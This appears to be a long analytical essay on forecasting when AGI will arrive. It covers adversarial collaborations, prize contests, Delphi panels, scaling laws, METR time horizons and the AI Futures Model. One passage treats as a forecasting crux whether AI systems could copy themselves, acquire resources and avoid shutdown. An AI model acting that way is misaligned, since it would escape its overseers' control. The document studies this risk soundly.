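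Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they cannot be proved wrong until far in the future. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimates fit this explanation well. The extreme forecasts are weaker evidence, because someone without this bias who expects slow change followed by very fast change would make the same forecasts.

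### The search for a crux

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and closer supervision. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

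In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Here they had to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

A question can be important to both sides and still be a poor crux. Suppose an optimist gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance and a sceptic gives it 20%. They consider whether, by 2030, an AI system will be able to learn an unfamiliar office job in a week:

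| | Chance of such a system by 2030 | Chance of AGI by 2040 if it exists | Chance of AGI by 2040 if it doesn't | Overall chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |

The overall chance is the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely each case is. For the optimist it is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%. The two forecasters are now 50 points apart, but in 2030 they will be 20 points apart whichever case occurs.

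This works because they disagree about the office-job system as well as about AGI. Suppose instead that both gave the system a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. The optimist would move to 80% if it appeared and 60% if it didn't, and the sceptic to 30% or 10%. Either way, they would still be 50 points apart. A good crux must therefore be a question that the two sides expect to be answered differently, and whose answer both would accept as evidence.

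The participants found few such questions. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. Sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the danger from 0.1% to 1%. Questions about AI's economic effects in the next few years, and about many of its abilities, were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

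By the end of the debate, the median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public gave to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which they would have learned about from the news without the debate.

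The result seems to reflect a disagreement about how to reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain it. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. No event before 2030 could easily settle which starting point is better. The organisers had also picked people because they disagreed strongly, and people with milder views might have changed their minds more.

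The exercise did reveal an unexpected agreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, a threshold close to some definitions of AGI. Yet when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. In a debate about "when AGI arrives", the two groups could easily have missed that they broadly agreed about AI's capabilities and disagreed about its consequences.

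Scientists who collaborate with their opponents report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said that it was complicated. Participants may have described themselves too favorably. But the scientists also had an advantage, since many could design an experiment together and see the result, while the AI forecasters had to wait until 2030.

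### Essays written for a prize

A contest can attract arguments from people whom no survey would reach. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making body financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that changed its mind about AI. It published its probabilities in advance, along with how far an entrant would have to move them:

| Claim | Fund's probability | Moves that would win $500,000 |
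|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% |
| Humanity loses control of AGI, with catastrophic results, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% |

The fund offered $1.5 million for an argument that moved its probability of AGI by 2043 below 3% or above 75%. It defined AGI as AI that could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly as such AI would.

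Entrants might reasonably have doubted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. So the fund asked a separate panel of superforecasters, which it saw as an impartial lay jury, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought an essay deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had not awarded one, the fund would pay at least $200,000.

The fund named its thresholds, which made it harder to claim afterwards that an essay had been influential when it had changed nothing. But the prizes were for changing the fund's opinion, and nobody could check whether a change brought it closer to the truth. Someone who thought 20% was about right could win $200,000 for the best reference work on the question, but the largest prizes were for arguments that moved the fund to a figure such as 2% or 80%.

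The contest never produced a result. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had supplied the probabilities, added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably not be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or about the danger if it arrived by 2070. The judges were employees whose estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and they stayed anonymous so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to a particular judge's beliefs. Two-thirds of the marks were for raising considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third were for clarifying concepts.

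The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Only one of the six winning entries was mainly about timing, and the other five were about risk. In the entry on timing, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years.

The announcement does not give the judges' probabilities from before or after they read the essays. According to the announcement, the judges rewarded some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected, and a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. When readers asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, the organisers replied that readers should not assume the winning entries had moved the judges very much. The organisers had asked for the best challenges to their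 own position, so the winners were naturally more sceptical about AI risk than they were.

A prize-winning essay is therefore poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, even when knowledgeable people choose it, though its argument may still be worth reading. The organisers could have learned more, with little extra effort, by having each judge write down a probability before and after reading each finalist. That would have shown which arguments changed the judges' probabilities, and whether judges who started with different probabilities shifted in the same direction.

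Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the XPT as the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The tournament had changed few participants' minds. The judges were presumably impressed by the finding that careful forecasters still thought the danger was small after months of hearing the experts' case.

### When discussion makes people more accurate

Discussion improves answers to some questions. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this on 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, 2018). Participants privately estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the original private ones. Even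 the average from just four groups, or twenty people, was more accurate than the average from thousands of people who had not talked.

Within a group, one person might remember the height of another building and someone else might spot an absurd guess. Keeping the groups apart was probably important because their remaining mistakes could then partly cancel, as they do when separate individuals' forecasts are averaged. If everyone had debated in one hall, a single confident speaker could have pushed everyone's estimate in the same wrong direction.

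An organiser could collect AGI dates in the same way, from many small groups that don't see each other's work. The gain might be much smaller. The Eiffel Tower has a known height and most people know something relevant to it, but five people discussing AGI may have only the same few graphs and some incompatible theories.

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the benefits of discussion without letting senior or talkative people dominate. Experts answer anonymously, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and found that Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two. Many of these studies used students and questions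 with known answers, so they differ from asking experts when AGI will arrive.

Estimates in Delphi panels also tend to converge, which can look like progress. In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at first and only about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody has been able to check which answer was closest.

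The best-known Delphi forecasts about machine intelligence come from Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Its panel on automation expected that by about 1990 a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. No machine in 1990 came close to understanding such a range of questions in ordinary English. Language models that could attempt them arrived in the 2020s, so the forecast was at least thirty years too early. The panel also expected robots to be widely used for household work and refuse collection by the late 1980s.

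The 1964 Delphi panel expected too much of AI, and the XPT's participants in 2022 expected too little. Seeing other people's reasons did not protect either group from an error that most of its members shared. One bad forecast doesn't refute Delphi, though, and the same panel might have done worse without it.

The Good Judgment Project's teams, which beat people working alone, got quick feedback that neither of these groups had. Their questions usually closed within months, so team members soon learned whose arguments had led to good forecasts. Questions about AGI can stay open for decades, and during that time a teammate with poor judgement can keep persuading the others.

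### What changes minds

Events seem to have changed more minds about AI than arguments have. Bengio told the Munk audience that he had thought superhuman AI was a long way off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many leading AI researchers at length, changed his view more recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he wrote that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

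Patel had already heard most of the arguments for short timelines, many from the people who first made them. The mathematical results probably changed how much weight he gave those arguments, so the earlier discussions may have been useful. Someone who had never thought about what success in mathematics would imply might have seen the same results and kept the same estimate.

Other well-informed people saw the same results and drew different conclusions. Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. One participant, the researcher Ege Erdil, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is harder to reach than expert-level thinking, so the difference in definitions explains part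 of the ten-year gap between his date and Patel's. The rest may come from different views about how far success in mathematics carries over to work in which computers can't check the answers. That question would make a good crux, because the two sides expect different results in other fields over the next few years.

Debate can help people make better use of the facts they have and combine evidence that different people hold. For example, an expert might notice that their 15% chance of AGI by 2070 is inconsistent with their 5% chance by 2100, or two opponents might realize that they mean different things by AGI. Critics of AGI surveys argue that debate adds no knowledge that none of the participants already has, which is true of facts about the world.

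Suppose two forecasters both start with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. Each then learns something that is twice as likely to be true if AGI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Each should now put the odds at 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the two things they learned are independent, both forecasters should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, once they share what they learned, even though nobody has collected any new data.

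If they had both read the same report, they should stay at 67%. But each may mistake the other's confidence for further evidence and go to 80% anyway. Public debates about AGI carry this risk because most speakers rely on the same public evidence.

Employees of AI companies are an exception. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts came from an unreleased model, so for some time its employees had strong evidence about AI and mathematics that outside forecasters lacked. An outsider could have learned a lot from arguing with them, if they were free to say what they had seen.

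## Do models and measurements do better than opinion?

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they know where the Moon is, how it moves and which alignments produce one. A mature science of intelligence would similarly give AGI forecasters an agreed measure of the distance between present systems and AGI, a law for how that distance shrinks, and a threshold at which AGI has arrived. A forecaster with all three could calculate a date. That date would still depend on how much companies spend and whether governments intervene, but much less on whose opinion the forecaster trusts.

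No such science exists, but researchers have measurements that supply parts of it. Forecasts built on these measurements start from what current systems can do, which Davidson's base rates leave out by design.

### Scaling laws and the missing threshold

Scaling laws are the most regular relationships in the field. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text and measure its average error. As they add computing power and data, the avoidable part of this error falls along a smooth curve. If each tenfold increase in computing power removes 10% of it, a hundredfold increase leaves 0.9², or 81%, and a thousandfold increase leaves 73%. Developers can fit such a curve to small, cheap models and predict the error of a much larger one before paying to train it. Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that carry a predictive signal,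 along with trends in computing power, which follow from the economics of hardware.

The curve predicts error on text, however, and nobody knows how small that error must be before a system can run a business or plan a research programme.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The "biological anchors" in her report included the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ basic operations, and all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. If the computation used in the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, it would reach the higher figure 34 years after the lower one.

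Cotra weighted these and several intermediate anchors by her own judgement and got a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved her personal median to about 2040. The report made her reasoning unusually easy to inspect, but biological evidence could not show which anchor was right.

### Benchmarks

Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do, but a perfect score usually means only that the test can no longer measure progress. Scores on FrontierMath went from 2% to 94% in about two years, and a forecaster who treated 100% as AGI would have been badly misled. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that questions from widely used tests have leaked into training data.

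The ten-ability score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed does have a threshold for AGI, 100%, but no established law for how the score rises over time. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart, it rose by 30 points, or about one percentage point a month. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But both systems scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is worth ten points. If each ability followed its own trend, that one would stay at zero and the total could never pass 90%. To choose between the two calculations, a forecaster has to guess when somebody will solve the memory problem.

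The research organisation Epoch AI avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As older tests become too easy, newer ones extend the scale. But as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the index's points have no meaning outside it. No one can tell from a gain of 15 points which jobs a system can now do.

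### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit that everyone understands: how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean.
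2. An AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is a number describing how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon at any success rate *p* is, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions:

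*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

A system with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a *β* of 1 has an 80% horizon of 8 × 0.25, or two hours. Its 99% horizon would be about five minutes, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. One of the original study's main authors estimates, in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, almost all free of faults. Many of the jobs for which Bouchard thinks AI is too unreliable need a success rate of at least 99%.

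The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time a system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

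In March 2025 the best system had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Nguyen and Fithian criticize other parts of the method but do not dispute the exponential growth. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the trend is not built into the calculation. But it is only a pattern in past results, and nobody has a theory that predicts how long it will last.

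### How much the horizon can bear

Estimates of any one system's horizon are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had run short of sufficiently hard tasks, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

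The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also change if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

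The choice of tasks has had a larger effect. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) used a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the AI systems and the basic method were the same.

Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal amounts of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from the easier range would have overestimated progress in the next one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty appears to increase fairly regularly with task length, which is somewhat reassuring about recent years, but the data contain few of the very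 long tasks that matter for AGI.

The most serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. The tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, while an employee draws on months of conversations and knowledge of the company. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where models operate a computer by looking at the screen. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter than METR's on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies.

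Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a far wider gap from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference from Redwood Research's figure may arise because Naam used extrapolated horizons at a higher success rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, forecasts based on the doubling time on METR's tasks will overstate how quickly AI improves at real work.

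In November METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one test, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another test the systems were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Growth on the older kind of task remained exponential.

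### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built the best-known forecasting model that uses the time horizon. Its AI Futures Model simulates the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, including the help that AI gives to AI research. It forecasts three main milestones:

| Milestone | When it is reached |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
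| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Only the last comes close to most definitions of AGI. The original version of the model used the time horizon to set how capable an Automated Coder would have to be.

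*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the group moved its forecasts earlier in April 2026. The group switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

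A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. It starts from an 80% horizon of three hours, which is about what METR measured for the best system in May 2026 and close to what LEAP's panellists had expected for the end of the year. It assumes a 2,000-hour work-year and a constant doubling time. Reaching a horizon of one work-year then takes log₂(2,000/3), or about 9.4 doublings, and reaching three work-years takes about 11.

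| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years to one work-year | Years to three work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, trend since 2024 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 5.5 months | Kokotajlo and Lifland, before April | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 7 months | METR, original trend since 2019 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

Kokotajlo's two changes together cut the wait from 5.0 years to 3.1. About 1.3 years of the reduction came from the faster doubling time, which he estimated partly from new data. The other half a year or so came from lowering the threshold because one system was impressive.

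Because the horizon grows exponentially, some large errors in its length have little effect on the forecast date. If the three-hour starting point were 2.3 times too long, the date would be 1.2 doublings later, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. If the horizon on real work were 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, the delay would be about 20 months, provided that both horizons doubled at the same speed.

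Changes in the doubling time matter more. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it. The horizon then reaches one work-year after about 2.1 years, instead of 3.1 with a constant doubling time, and becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches one work-year after about 4.8 years. It is hard to tell from the results so far which of these cases is right, even though their dates are years apart.

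The real model does not assume constant doubling, so it needs a figure for how the pace will change. According to METR's note, changing this one setting can move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. The argument for expecting the doublings to speed up is that AGI should be able to do tasks of any length that people can do, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is reasonable, but it gives no date for when the acceleration will start.

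It has also not been shown which threshold matters. METR's tasks do not involve working with other people, which most projects lasting months require. An AI with a three-year horizon on such tasks might be able to replace an engineer for three years, or it might need a manager's regular help to do so.

### Replacing the horizon with other guesses

By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to locate the milestone, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift" (how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies), and gave uplift the most weight.

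They also published a simple version of the uplift calculation. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the calculation uses the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, giving May 2028.

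Better evidence about the present uplift could move this date by a year or more. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated the uplift at 4 in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would move the forecast for the Automated Coder to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it to autumn 2027.

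The doubling time also relied on staff surveys. Anthropic employees' answers had gone from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group adjusted this to about 3.5 months because one model, Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. So some of the most important inputs to a model meant to improve on opinion surveys came from an opinion survey. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

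All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found mildly encouraging. The agreement would mean more if different people had set the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift results before setting his inputs.

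The group's final forecasts in August show how much judgement remained. Each person chose their own inputs and weights, and then adjusted the result for things the model leaves out:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
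| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible. The three forecasters shared a model and read the same evidence, yet their 90% dates are up to forty years apart. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

### A surprise three months later

The model underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's investigation of Anthropic that the speed-up had reached 1.7 times.

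As part of its response, the group kept only the model's simulations in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later. A simpler calculation, which extended the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing which experiments to run), gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028.

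Filtering makes sense if the model is right and events have followed one of its less likely paths. But a model that gave such low odds to what happened may well have a faulty assumption, which every simulation that passes the filter would share. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They still gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

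The measurement behind the revision is also uncertain. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also relied on judgement when it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that guess.

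Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the investigation, took the result very seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argued that if faster research produces AI that speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR had measured only progress towards automating AI research. Many people who expect AGI to arrive late accept that AI research may soon be automated. They doubt that automated researchers could quickly master every other field, since that may require data nobody has collected. METR's report gives them no reason to change that view. One direct test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, suggests that even the automation of research is some way off. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarises the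 early evidence from it as "No". That result is compatible with AI making researchers much faster without replacing them.

### Which measurements would replace guesses

When a survey respondent's date turns out wrong, nobody can tell whether the respondent misjudged the speed of progress or the difficulty of the goal. With a published model, critics can change one input and see how far the date moves. The group's failure in November was visible within three months because it had published probabilities for something measurable. *AI 2027* could be checked the same way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put the pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. They got that figure by averaging categories of prediction, and averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

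Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test influential models as rigorously as scientists test climate models, and to keep comparing them with what happens. Such tests would expose bad assumptions sooner. Better data could remove the need for some assumptions.

Coding uplift is probably the easiest input to improve. A company could randomly choose which projects may use its newest AI system and compare how long they take. Assigning projects instead of asking for volunteers would prevent AI enthusiasts from opting out. To improve estimates of the time horizon, researchers need to measure how long people take to complete long tasks. They also need to draw tasks at random from real work and have the people who would use the results judge their quality. Repeating these measurements every few months in several occupations would show whether time horizons in law or engineering management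 grow as fast as those in software.

The threshold will be harder to measure, because nobody can observe it until a system crosses it. Software engineering may provide the first case. If an AI company reaches the point where it would rather lose its engineers than its AI, researchers can use the time horizon and uplift at that time to see whether one work-year, three or some other figure was right. Forecasters would then have a measured threshold for one occupation, but they would still have to judge whether it applied to others.

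## How should estimates this uncertain be used in decisions?

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI while forecasts of AGI still differ by decades. Some people argue that they should ignore the forecasts, others that they should use them to prepare for several possible futures, and others that they should put an explicit probability into each decision.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nothing reliable supports these numbers. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject are not enough. Someone who offers odds on a horse race need not explain them, because nobody has to bet, but a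 company has no choice if a government forbids it to release an AI model openly.

A government that restricted AI because AGI seemed near would owe people a similar justification. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using forecasts, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. They think policymakers should ignore the results of surveys that simply add up researchers' answers, presumably including ESPAI's median year.

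Defenders of explicit estimates reply that a government that postpones a safety law because AGI seems far away has acted on a low probability, whether or not anyone wrote it down. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accuses the two of assuming that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. Its example comes from early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its exponential growth, while others doubted the worst scenarios because the world usually changes slowly. The first group was right, but the example shows only that waiting can be dangerous. The reply also mentions a false alarm, the Halley's Comet scare of 1910.

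80,000 Hours compares the situation to a plane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. A passenger should not treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board. The analogy is persuasive because a passenger who skips a flight gives up little and hardly affects anyone else. Stopping AI development would mean giving up far more, and much of the loss would fall on people who had not agreed to it.

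Explicit numbers help to expose disagreements. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower, cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had given only the label, nobody would have known how high she thought the risk was.

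A single number can also hide how little evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes separately reporting the evidence for an outcome, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6 and the ignorance is 3/6. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

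Lohn's method would show a government whether it mainly lacks information, but the government would still have to decide what to do in the meantime. If a precaution is worthwhile when the chance of a star is above 20%, the evidence for a star (17%) is below that threshold and the single probability (33%) is above it, so somebody has to choose how to count the unseen sides.

### When the exact probability matters

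Suppose an AI disaster would cause a loss of 100 units, and one forecaster gives it a 2% chance while another gives it 30%. A precaution that costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L* is worthwhile if the probability of the loss, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*.

| | Precaution costing 1 unit | Precaution costing 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile if the probability is above | 1% | 20% |
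| Expected gain at 2% | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 20 = −18 |
| Expected gain at 30% | 30 − 1 = 29 | 30 − 20 = 10 |

Although one forecaster thinks the disaster is fifteen times as likely as the other does, both should support the cheap precaution and disagree only about the expensive one.

The same figures show how much a better forecast is worth. A government that found both forecasters equally credible would use the average, 16%, and reject the expensive precaution. If research could show which forecaster was right, there would be an even chance of discovering that the expensive precaution was worth 10 units. The research would therefore be worth up to 5 units. It would be worth nothing for the cheap precaution, because the government would buy that whichever forecaster was right.

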